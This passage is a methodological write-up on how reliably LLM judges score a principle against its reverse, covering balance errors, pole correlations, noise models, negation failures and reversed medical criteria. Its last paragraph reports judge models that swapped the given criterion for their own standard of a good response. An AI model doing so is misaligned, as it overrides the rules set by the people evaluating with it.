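Their filter is meant to remove principles on which nearly every response scored the same, but it removes only the extreme cases. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly the scores spread over the scale. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to using 2^H marks equally often, so the cut-off of 1.5 bits corresponds to about 2.8 marks. "Acknowledges uncertainty" passed with the equivalent of 3.6 marks, compared with 8.0 for "prescriptive". The average score for "acknowledges uncertainty" is only 2.22, so most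 responses must score near the bottom of the scale, and the pole correlation will depend heavily on the minority that express doubt.

Choosing responses by score guarantees some variety. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) chose 300 model responses for human rating, drawing them from the low, middle and high thirds of the scores LLM judges had given. The same method would suit a test of the two poles, but the resulting correlation would apply to that deliberately varied set, and ordinary responses would probably give a weaker one.

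### Bunched scores and ties

Scores can also bunch together when the responses do differ. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with one response meant to be better and one meant to be worse. Two of the strongest judges gave the worse responses an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. Judges gave both responses the same rating in about 23% to 48% of cases on a 1–10 scale and about 43% to 69% on a 1–5 scale, depending on the judge.

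Those were ratings of overall quality, and judges seem to score narrow principles less generously. The average follow scores for the ten principles in the APM benchmark range from 2.22 to 7.26, so its judge did use the lower half of the scale.

The effect of bunching on the two checks depends on where the scores bunch. If they bunch near 8 for both questions, the balance error is about 5 and the signed mean is about +5, so the problem is obvious. If the follow scores bunch near 8 and the avoid scores near 3, the balance error looks excellent, and the pole correlation depends on the few responses with other scores.

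Suppose nine of ten responses get 8 for following the principle and 3 for avoiding it, while the tenth gets 2 and 9. The balance error is 0 and the pole correlation is −1. If the tenth response instead gets 2 for avoiding the principle, the balance error rises to only 0.7, but the pole correlation becomes +1. A scatter plot of the scores would show that the correlation depends on one response, as would a count of how many responses share the most common pair of scores.

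A finer scale helps less than its number of marks suggests. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 responses in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible marks, and 75% to almost 100% of the scores were multiples of five.

Gondara and colleagues measured how finely a scale separates responses in practice by dividing 1 by the probability that two randomly chosen responses get the same score. If this probability is 0.10, the judge separates responses about as well as it would with 10 equally common marks. By this measure, the 0–100 scale had 7 to 10 effective marks and a 1–5 scale had 3 to 4, so going from 5 marks to 101 only doubled or tripled the effective number.

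Ties also complicate rank correlation, the obvious alternative to Pearson's r. Kendall's tau, for example, is based on whether the two scores put each pair of responses in the same order or in opposite orders. It has the advantage of not assuming that the scores lie on a straight line, but it has two versions that treat ties differently.

Suppose three responses have follow scores of 9, 7 and 2 and avoid scores of 3, 3 and 8. The two sets of scores put two of the three pairs in opposite orders, and the third pair is tied on avoid scores. Tau-a divides by all three pairs and gives −0.67. Tau-b reduces the divisor to allow for the tie and gives −0.82, so the judge looks better even though it gave the first two responses the same avoid score.

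The choice between tau-a and tau-b can reverse a ranking. When Gondara and colleagues compared scoring formats by their agreement with GPT-4's scores, plain accept-or-reject verdicts ranked best under tau-b for two of the three judges, but last under tau-a for one of those two. Anyone who uses a rank correlation for the poles should state the version and the share of ties.

Another remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the language model assigns to each before it produces one. This gives a finer score than the single number the judge prints. If a judge is 60% likely to answer 8 and 40% likely to answer 9, the weighted score is 8.4. If the other 40% is on 7 instead, the weighted score is 7.6, although 8 is the most likely printed answer in both cases.

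*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that such weighted scores generally matched or beat printed ratings at picking the better of two responses. The method failed for Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, because it didn't follow the prompts. Weighted scores also break ties, but they don't correct a judge's tendency to score generously.

### Pooling principles

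With ten principles and a few hundred responses, computing a single correlation across all the pairs of scores can make a useless judge look excellent.

Suppose a judge scores four responses on two principles:

| Principle | Follow scores | Avoid scores | Balance error | Pole correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 8, 9, 8, 9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gentle | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
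| Both together | all eight | all eight | 0.5 | −0.96 |

Within each principle, the follow score does not predict the avoid score. The pooled correlation is −0.96 because one principle has low follow scores and high avoid scores, and the other has the reverse. The judge has detected only that the responses are generally gentle and rarely express doubt. It could produce the same scores without reading these four responses, just from knowing how chatbots usually respond.

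The effect would be smaller but still substantial with the benchmark's real averages. Suppose each principle's mean avoid score is 11 minus its mean follow score, both sets of scores have the same standard deviation, and the two are unrelated within every principle. The averages and standard deviations that Spohn and colleagues published would then imply a pooled correlation of about −0.35. A reader could mistake this for weak evidence that the judge tells the poles apart, even though the judge can't do so on any principle.

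Pooling can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose that on one principle the follow scores are 7, 8 and 9 and the avoid scores are 9, 8 and 7, and that on another the follow scores are 2, 3 and 4 and the avoid scores are 4, 3 and 2. The pole correlation is −1 for each principle but +0.81 for the two together. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The pooled signed mean is also misleading, because the judge scores 5 points too high on the first principle and 5 points too low on the second, which averages to 0.

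The simplest solution is to report the balance error, signed mean and pole correlation separately for each principle. Averaging the separate correlations avoids the pooling problem, but it can hide a failure on a single principle. If nine principles have correlations of −0.9 and one has +0.9, the average is −0.72, which looks good even though the judge scores one principle backwards.

If you need a single figure, *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a better one. The method was designed for studies that measure each person several times, and it removes the differences between people before calculating the correlation. For a judge, we treat each principle as a person. We subtract the principle's average follow score from each of its follow scores and its average avoid score from each of its avoid scores, then calculate one correlation from the pooled results.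 In the two examples above, this gives 0 and −1, the same as the correlations within each principle.

Bakdash and Marusich recommend plotting the data as well, because a common correlation near zero has several possible causes. The variables may be unrelated in every group, the relationship may run in different directions in different groups, or the scores may cover too narrow a range.

Differences between prompts can cause the same problem within one principle. A request for an advertising slogan tends to produce persuasive responses, and a request for the boiling point of water doesn't. A judge that sees the prompt could therefore get a strong pole correlation even if its scores depended only on the request.

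Landesberg found a large effect of this kind when GPT-5 rated the overall quality of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses, but 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. Those differences accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the judge's scores.

For the two poles, the equivalent test needs several responses to each prompt, ideally in contrasting styles. If we subtract each prompt's average follow and avoid scores before computing the pole correlation, the result shows whether the judge can tell a persuasive slogan from a dull one.

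## Separating judged position, shared bias and noise

A judge with a pole correlation of −0.5 may have a bias that pushes both scores the same way, or it may just be erratic. Averaging several runs helps if the judge is erratic but not if it is biased. Asking each question twice about each response can show which problem the judge has, which is impossible with only one pair of scores per response.

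### A model of the two scores

The model splits each score into four parts:

s+ = m + t + b + e1

s− = m − t + b + e2

- **m** is the midpoint of the scale, which is 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.
- **t** is the judged position, or how far toward the principle the judge places the response. It raises the follow score and lowers the avoid score by the same amount.
- **b** is the shared bias, which moves both scores in the same direction.
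- **e1** and **e2** are noise, the part of each score that changes when the judge scores the same response again.

Ignoring noise, a judge that gives the cycling sales pitch 8 for persuasiveness and 3 for the opposite has a judged position of 2.5 and no bias. If it gives 8 and 7, the judged position is only 0.5 and the bias is 2, so bias accounts for 2 of the 2.5 points between that 8 and the midpoint.

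Adding the two scores cancels t:

s+ + s− = 2m + 2b + e1 + e2.

The sum therefore differs from 2m, or 11, by 2b + e1 + e2. This balance error depends only on bias and noise, so a judge that always scores in the middle of the scale can pass the balance test.

Subtracting the scores and halving the result cancels b instead:

(s+ − s−)/2 = t + (e1 − e2)/2.

This half-difference estimates the judged position. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the half-difference has half the noise variance of a single score. Half the sum of the two scores, minus m, estimates the bias.

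The judged position can be wrong. A judge that mistakes length for persuasiveness will score long responses too high on persuasiveness and too low on its opposite. This error changes sign with the question, just as a correct judgement would, so it becomes part of t and neither check can detect it.

For the pole correlation, suppose that t, b and the noise are independent of one another and that both questions are equally noisy. The midpoint is constant and drops out, which leaves

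Cov(s+, s−) = Cov(t + b, −t + b) = Var(b) − Var(t).

Each score has variance Var(t) + Var(b) + Var(e), so

r = [Var(b) − Var(t)] / [Var(t) + Var(b) + Var(e)].

A bias b that is the same for every response has no variance, so it leaves r unchanged, but it shifts every sum by 2b. For example, the judge whose sums were all 15 has a bias of 2 on every response and a perfect pole correlation. With enough responses, the noise averages out and the signed mean is twice the average bias.

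### When the model misleads

In Feldman Barrett and Russell's example, the covariance of enthusiasm and hostility has the same form, with pleasantness in place of t and energy in place of b. The shared part is real in that case, because both feelings are energetic. A large b is therefore evidence against the judge only if the two questions are about true opposites.

The scale can also create a shared part. Even without any bias or noise, true opposites scored on Russell and Carroll's unipolar scales correlate at −0.467, and the model would attribute about 27% of the variance to b. This happens because the two scores have a higher sum for a response far from neutral in either direction than for a neutral one.

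The bias may also depend on the judged position. The covariance is still Var(b) − Var(t) in that case, but the two sets of scores no longer have the same spread:

Var(s+) − Var(s−) = 4 Cov(t, b).

In an earlier example, the follow scores were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the avoid scores were 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The judged position rises from −2 to 4, and the bias rises with it from −1.5 to 0.5. If one question's scores are much more spread out than the other's, either the bias varies with position or one question is noisier.

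Finally, scores can't go past the ends of the scale. If t is 4 and b is 2, the follow score should be 11.5, but the judge can only give 10. The avoid score is still 3.5, so the estimated bias falls from 2 to 1.25. Noise also looks smaller near the top of the scale, because scores that would have varied above 10 all become 10.

### What a correlation near zero means

Spohn and colleagues took a correlation near 0 to mean conflation, but complete conflation without noise gives a correlation of +1. In the model, complete conflation means that t is 0 for every response and only b varies.

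Partial conflation can produce a correlation of 0. Suppose a judge overlooks the word "avoid" for a proportion p of the responses and scores them for following the principle both times. For those responses, everything that should have been judged position becomes shared bias. If the responses average out at the midpoint and there is no noise,

r = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A correlation of 0 then means the judge overlooks "avoid" for half of the responses, while −0.8 means it does so for one in ten. Spohn and colleagues' interpretation fits such a judge, but heavy noise or near-identical responses can also bring the correlation close to 0.

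### Asking each question twice

To measure the noise, the judge scores every response twice under each question, in separate conversations so that it can't see its earlier answers. Position and bias are the same both times, so the difference between the two scores contains only noise and has variance 2Var(e).

Here are two judges with the same pole correlation:

| | Var(t) | Var(b) | Var(e) | Pole correlation | Variance of the difference between repeats |
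|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judge | 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Erratic judge | 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 8 |

The repeats also let us work backwards from the scores to the three variances. Let V be the variance of the scores for one question, C the covariance between follow and avoid scores, and D the variance of the difference between repeats. Then

Var(e) = D/2

Var(t) = (V − D/2 − C)/2

Var(b) = (V − D/2 + C)/2.

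For the biased judge, V is 6, C is −3 and D is 2, which gives back 1 for noise, 4 for judged position and 1 for shared bias. For the erratic judge, V is 8, C is −4 and D is 8, which gives 4 for noise, 4 for judged position and 0 for shared bias.

A shortcut for removing the effect of noise is to divide the pole correlation by the correlation between repeats, which is 5/6 for the biased judge and 1/2 for the erratic one. This gives the pole correlation each judge would have without noise, −0.6 for the biased judge and −1 for the erratic one. Averaging four runs would move the erratic judge's pole correlation from −0.5 to −0.8, but the biased judge's only from −0.5 to −0.57.

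The same measurements distinguish the possible causes of a correlation near 0:

| Judge and responses | Var(t) | Var(b) | Var(e) | Pole correlation | Correlation between repeats | Variance of the difference between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-conflated judge, varied responses | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Random scores from 1 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.25 | 0 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Good judge, nearly identical responses | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

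If the repeats correlate strongly, the judge is mixing position with bias. If they correlate weakly, the variance of their difference shows whether the judge is very noisy or the responses are too similar.

It also helps to compute the repeat variance separately for each question. A judge that overlooks "avoid" on only some runs will score the follow question consistently and the avoid question erratically, and pooling the two variances would hide this difference.

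### How much noise to expect

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each score the same responses 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for a response had a standard deviation of about 0.60. With normally distributed noise of this size and no bias, the balance error would be 2 × 0.60/√π, or about 0.7. Small differences in balance error between judges may therefore be due to noise alone.

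Noise made up 44.7% of the variance in Yagubyan's scores, but the responses were deliberately close in quality and averaged above 9 out of 10, so little else varied. Scores in the APM benchmark are more widely spread. There, a judge with noise of 0.60 and no varying bias would produce a pole correlation of about −0.96 for "prescriptive" and −0.86 for "gentle". Noise of this size can't explain a correlation near 0 unless the responses hardly differ.

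*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, by Zhu (2026), shows that the choice of responses strongly affects reliability statistics. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed.

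Correlations between repeats have the same weakness, so they should be reported with the variances. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unfit to judge. Zhu objects that the measured reliability depends partly on the samples scored.

The model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, also affects the noise. Yagubyan had the two models compare pairs of responses repeatedly and measured how often a verdict differed from the majority. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced that rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeats should use the same temperature as the real scoring, which was 1 for the judge in the APM benchmark.

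### What repeats can't reveal

Repeating a prompt word for word doesn't show how much the scores depend on its wording. When Yagubyan used a second prompt with the same meaning, the preferred response changed in 5 of 20 cases. Choi and colleagues gave judges four versions of each prompt: the original and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Using a different version for each repeat would count sensitivity to wording as noise, whereas using a single version would leave the effects of wording hidden in t and b.

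Repeated scoring also can't reveal errors that the judge makes every time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of the 12 essay judges passed a common reliability threshold with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. Yet each judge's scores were biased in its own direction, so repeating the scoring makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Asking about the opposite pole reveals some of these consistent errors. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. It may tend to answer yes, or it may detect content that isn't there. If Zhu had also asked whether each item was missing, a tendency to answer yes (part of b) would have produced too many yeses to that question as well, while false detections (part of t) would have produced too few.

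### Bias in personality questionnaires

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used the same algebra to study questionnaires. They gave 56 language models a personality test of 300 statements and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Agreeing with some statements raises the score for a trait, and agreeing with others lowers it. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it.

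For each trait, a respondent's average answer to the forward statements corresponds to the follow score, and their average answer to the reversed statements corresponds to the avoid score. The table shows the correlations between the two averages.

| Trait | 56 language models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
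| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

People who agreed with the forward statements tended to disagree with the reversed ones, but among models, higher agreement with one set tended to go with higher agreement with the other.

Each average covers at least 24 statements, so little noise remains. Without Var(e), the formula for r rearranges to

Var(b) / [Var(t) + Var(b)] = (1 + r)/2.

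For neuroticism, this attributes 84% of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9% of the variation between people. Across all five traits, this share ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people.

Meyer and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. Five models gave the same answer to every statement, but leaving them out only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Many reversed statements contain a negation, which language models often mishandle. Removing those statements changed the correlations by −0.03 to +0.08. A judge could therefore have a large shared bias even if the prompt for the opposite pole contains no "not" or "avoid".

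A general habit of agreeing doesn't explain the results either, because some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. On average, the ten proprietary models were about half as biased as the open-weight models, but still more biased than the average person.

The bias also made one-sided questionnaires look reliable. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a respondent answers related items. Across 29 questionnaires and decision tasks, alpha for models was between 0.85 and 0.96 when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but fell to around zero or below when the directions were balanced. A judge that scores only how far responses follow a principle could look consistent for the same reason.

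These percentages don't apply directly to judges. The models were describing themselves, and a model may not have a stable personality for t to measure. A judge scores a response, which can be more or less persuasive regardless of who judges it, so there is a real property for t to measure.

The study also measured variation between models, while the pole correlation measures variation between responses scored by one model. Suppose two judges both have a pole correlation of −1 across a set of responses that average out at the midpoint. One has a constant bias of +2, so its scores average 7.5 on both questions. The other has a constant bias of −2, so its scores average 3.5 on both. Across the two judges, the average scores on the two questions correlate at +1. The questionnaire results therefore give more reason to expect balance errors than to expect weak pole correlations.

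### Models rating words

Rating words is closer to what a judge does. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models, including the APM judge gpt-oss-120b, rate more than 100,000 words on properties such as concreteness and humour. Each model rated each word five times, which let Kriegmair and Wulff separate noise from three stable parts of the ratings: the rating of each word that the models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's own deviations on particular words. These word-specific deviations accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average.

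For 13 of the 14 properties, the models answered only one question about each word, so an unusual rating could reflect either the word's judged position or a model's bias specific to that word. For the other property, valence (how positive or negative a word is), the models rated positivity and negativity separately from 0 to 3. Kriegmair and Wulff subtracted one rating from the other, which cancels any bias the two share.

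Valence also had the smallest share of model-specific variance, at 4.8%. The subtraction may have helped reduce this share, but the models may just agree about which words are positive. If the models also rated valence with a single question, the comparison would show how much of the agreement comes from the subtraction.

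## What happens when the criterion is reversed

Researchers test whether a judge follows the direction of a criterion by keeping the response fixed and reversing the property they ask about. (*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) studies *scale reversal*, which instead renumbers the scale and leaves the property unchanged.) Of the two main experiments that reverse the property, one found three judges that did well on both checks, but the other found a judge that usually gave the same verdict on a criterion and its reverse.

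### Choosing a judge for the APM benchmark

Spohn and colleagues ran both checks on medium-sized and large models, using UltraChat responses in their original wording. This gave a balance error for each judge and a pole correlation for each judge on each principle.

The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, which had consistently low balance errors and strong negative correlations. Only Qwen-27B and Qwen-35B-A3B scored similarly well, but both ran much more slowly on the researchers' hardware, which helped decide the choice. Qwen-27B did about as well as the much larger gpt-oss-120b, so passing the checks doesn't seem to require an especially large judge.

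The comparison may understate how well the candidates can tell a principle from its opposite, because ordinary chatbot responses share a default style and so vary little on some principles. The benchmark also uses responses from models given specific instructions, such as one told to be persuasive and one told not to be. Running both checks on these responses would be a fairer test.

The proof that an assistant gains nothing by ignoring its user holds for any judge, even one that cannot tell a principle from its opposite, because the random signs cancel the judge's bias. Spohn and colleagues still wanted a judge that passed the checks, because high scores for both a principle and its opposite add systematic noise to training labels.

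### Reversing medical criteria

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on HealthBench, a set of conversations about health, each with its own list of criteria written by clinicians. The judge gives a yes or no on whether a response meets a criterion, instead of a score.

The experiment used 1,000 conversations, with responses from two other small models, Gemma and LLaMA. A third model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite. Since the conversation and the response stayed the same, the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped for 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

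| Judge's two verdicts | Gemma's responses | LLaMA's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Meets one version of the criterion but not the other | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| Meets both versions | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| Meets neither version | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the verdicts on a criterion and its reverse should add up to 1. The balance error is then the share of verdicts that didn't flip, which is 0.83 for Gemma and 0.68 for LLaMA. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 0.5. The signed means are −0.82 and −0.62, so nearly all the sums that miss 1 are too low, because the judge answered "not met" to almost everything.

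The judge's verdicts on a criterion and its reverse were almost uncorrelated for both models (about +0.02), so LLaMA's higher flip rate doesn't mean that the judge handled those reversals better. For Gemma's responses, the judge accepted one version of the criterion 133 times and the other 51 times. If those verdicts were unrelated, we would expect 17.0% of them to differ, and 16.8% did. For LLaMA's responses, the judge accepted the two versions 283 and 101 times. Unrelated verdicts would differ in 32.7% of cases, compared with the observed 32.2%.

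These correlations pool many different criteria, which can hide a relationship within each one. For example, if the judge rejects both versions of some criteria because they are too vague or demanding, the pooled correlation rises. But the flip rates alone are not evidence that the judge responded to the reversal.

### How much of this is the judge's fault

A companion experiment reversed the response instead of the criterion. For each of 500 conversations, Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. Across the 493 usable pairs, the judge favored the response meant to meet the criterion in 37.7%, favored the one meant to violate it in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in 44.4%.

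By these counts, the judge accepted 59% of the responses that should have met the criterion and 40% of those that should have violated it. Either it struggled with the original criteria or Mistral-7B often failed to write what it was told to. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the judge can't apply a criterion reliably, its failure on the reversed version is weak evidence about reversal.

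The reversed criteria may also be flawed. Bagaria and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires a response to name a standard second-line drug class and a correct starting dose. If the reversed version requires an incorrect dose, a response that gives no dose meets neither version, so "not met" is the right verdict both times. An exact complement would require that the response lack the drug class, the correct dose, or both, but a small model might not write such a clumsy sentence.

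The researchers also checked the reversed criteria by hand, but a reader can easily mistake a contrary for a reversal because its meaning looks opposite. Some of the 824 double rejections for Gemma are therefore probably correct. To find out how many, people would have to judge both versions of each criterion.

The contrast with gpt-oss-120b is also less stark than it looks. That judge is much larger, reasons before it answers, and scored style from 1 to 10, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave yes-or-no verdicts on detailed medical requirements. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

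### Two causes and the patterns they leave

A judge may fail a reversal test because it overlooks the negation, or because the general quality of a response affects both scores. The table gives invented scores for four responses. The second judge ignores the word "avoid". The third applies it, but adds 2 points to both scores for good writing and subtracts 2 from both for bad writing.

| Response | Accurate judge: follow + avoid | Judge that overlooks "avoid" | Judge swayed by quality |
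|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, well written | 8 + 3 = 11 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Persuasive, badly written | 8 + 3 = 11 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Not persuasive, well written | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Not persuasive, badly written | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Balance error | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Pole correlation | −1 | +1 | −0.22 |

A judge that overlooks "avoid" and a judge swayed by quality make similar balance errors, but the sum depends on how persuasive the response is in the first case and how well written it is in the second. A separate quality rating, preferably from people, can therefore help identify the cause.

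The signed mean also helps if the test covers several principles. A judge that always overlooks "avoid" has a signed mean of twice its average follow score, minus 11. With the averages from the APM benchmark, that would be about +3.5 for "gentle", because most responses are gentle, and −6.6 for "acknowledges uncertainty", because few responses do so. If response quality is affecting the scores, it should shift the signed mean in the same direction for every principle, since the responses are the same.

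Replacing the negation with an antonym may help if the judge overlooks the word "avoid", but not if it scores good writing higher regardless of the question.

An overlooked reversal can't explain most of the HealthBench results. If the judge had overlooked the reversal, it would have accepted the reversed criterion whenever it accepted the original. But when it accepted either version, it also accepted the other at most 16% of the time for Gemma's responses and at most 31% for LLaMA's. These results would fit better with a judge that rated the responses poorly, or with criteria that a response can fail in both versions.

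The wording of the criteria may also have affected the verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the response. The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common verdict. Words such as "not" and "fails" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. If the judge associates these words with rejection, adding "not" to reverse a criterion could itself produce a "not met" verdict.

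But a perfect judge's verdicts could also be partly predictable. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a criterion that describes a serious mistake should usually get "not met" because most responses don't make that mistake.

### Negation in current models

Language models have long tended to overlook negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models of the time were even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. More recent models still make such errors, although larger ones now seem to make fewer.

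*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) tests eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and their negations, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The benchmark contains about 105,000 pairs of prompts on facts, logic and images, with negations using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For each original question a model answered correctly, the paper checks whether the model gave the same answer to the negated version.

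| Model | Repeated its original answer despite the negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B-IT | 37.4% |

These rates probably overstate the problem for judges. People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat "not" as a mistake. Asking a judge to score how far a response avoids being persuasive is more natural. The models also had to produce a different answer, while a judge only has to reverse its score.

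The pattern of errors may still matter for judges, because the models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If judges do the same, they will overlook "avoid" most often for responses that clearly follow or clearly lack the principle, and these responses affect the pole correlation most.

A judge that overlooks "avoid" for a quarter of the responses has a pole correlation of −0.5 by the earlier formula, 2p − 1. If those responses are extreme enough to account for half the variation in the follow scores, the correlation is 0.

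Yoon and colleagues also examined the models' internals and found that a negation mainly suppresses the original answer and promotes another answer of the same kind. When the suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) likewise found that models with almost perfect accuracy on ordinary prompts did much worse on negated ones, even though the negation shifted their probabilities in the right direction.

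A judge's printed score might not show a similar shift. It could stay at 8 when the prompt changes from "follows" to "avoids", even though lower scores have become more likely. Weighting each possible score by its probability would show the shift.

Some tests are more encouraging. *NegNLI-BR* (2026), a benchmark of negation in Brazilian Portuguese, tests whether models can tell how two sentences are logically related. Many recent open models, including small ones, handled negation well on this benchmark.

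The form of the negation can also matter. In a test of reasoning about probability, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a negation was a prefix or the word "not", even though the meaning was identical. A judge might therefore score "informal" and "not formal" differently. Comparing such wordings on the same responses is an easy way to find out whether a poor result comes from the judge's assessment of the response or from the phrasing.

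### Positive and negative framing

A judge may also apply a principle less well when the principle describes what a response should avoid. In *C3AI* (2025), Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues studied principles for constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of rules. They had Llama-3-8B apply each of 185 principles separately to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations where people had already chosen the response they preferred.

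Across all the principles, the model agreed with people 57.8% of the time. The odds of agreement were 1.27 times as high for positively framed principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", as for negatively framed ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe the model as 27% more likely to agree with people on positively framed principles, but a 27% increase in odds is a smaller percentage increase in probability. For example, if the model agreed with people 55% of the time on negatively framed principles, odds 1.27 times as high would mean about 61% agreement on positively framed ones.

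This gap could appear even if the model read the negative principles correctly. The study compared different principles, not two versions of the same one, and a judge can apply a principle perfectly and still disagree with people. For instance, a principle that forbids financial advice may count against the response that people found more helpful. That principle was among the three with the lowest agreement, all at about 51%. No principle fell below 50%, which might have happened if the model often chose the more aggressive response when asked for the less aggressive one.

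A direct test would use matched wordings for the same responses. The judge should pick the same response for "most reliable" and "least unreliable", and the opposite one for "least reliable". If it didn't, the wording would be the cause, since the responses and the property would be the same.

Kyrychenko and colleagues saw roughly the opposite pattern when they trained two models on such principles and had Llama-3-8B compare their responses with those of an untrained baseline. The trained models tended to do best on negatively framed principles. The judge preferred their responses about 63% of the time on a principle against aggression, compared with about 25% on a positively framed one about putting humanity first. There were exceptions, including the lowest result, which was for a negatively framed principle. This experiment measures what the models learned to write, so it doesn't contradict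 the earlier result about how a judge chooses.

### Criteria that describe faults

Some scoring systems subtract points for faults, so the judge must answer "yes" when a response does something bad. A judge swayed by quality may answer "yes" as a favourable verdict on a good response, wrongly marking it as having the fault.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with detailed instructions to the judge. The benchmark has 649 questions about Chinese law and 12,337 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. One criterion deducts points if the response wrongly describes a man's refusal to return a flying disc as fraud. The prompt tells the judge to decide whether the response fits the criterion's description, not whether the response is good.

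In the first of two worked examples, the criterion is that the response "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information". The correct verdict is "false" because the response gives sound advice. In the second, the criterion is that the response is verbose, and the verdict is again "false" because the response is concise.

With these instructions, the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of the criteria. This figure combines criteria for merits and faults, and there is no comparison with a shorter prompt. The instructions show that the designers saw a risk of confusion, but not how often judges would make the mistake without them.

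Other judge prompts take similar precautions. The one in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* includes an example with the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) avoids words like "pass" and "fail". Its judges choose whether what the criterion describes "IS present" or "IS NOT present" in the text. This wording makes sense for both merits and faults, and it would also suit a follow-or-avoid prompt.

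Warnings in the prompt may help models handle negation. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) found that prompts with warnings or an assigned persona improved accuracy on negation tasks by up to 3.17% overall, and by up to 25.14% on one type of negation. Their tasks didn't involve judging, so the gain for a judge could be larger or smaller.

Recent judges sometimes replace the criterion with a different standard for a good response. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which the criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted a response in English because it matched the language of the user's prompt. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a response that described the right software filter because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard, although the criterion didn't require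 that. These are selected errors, so they don't show how common the problem is.

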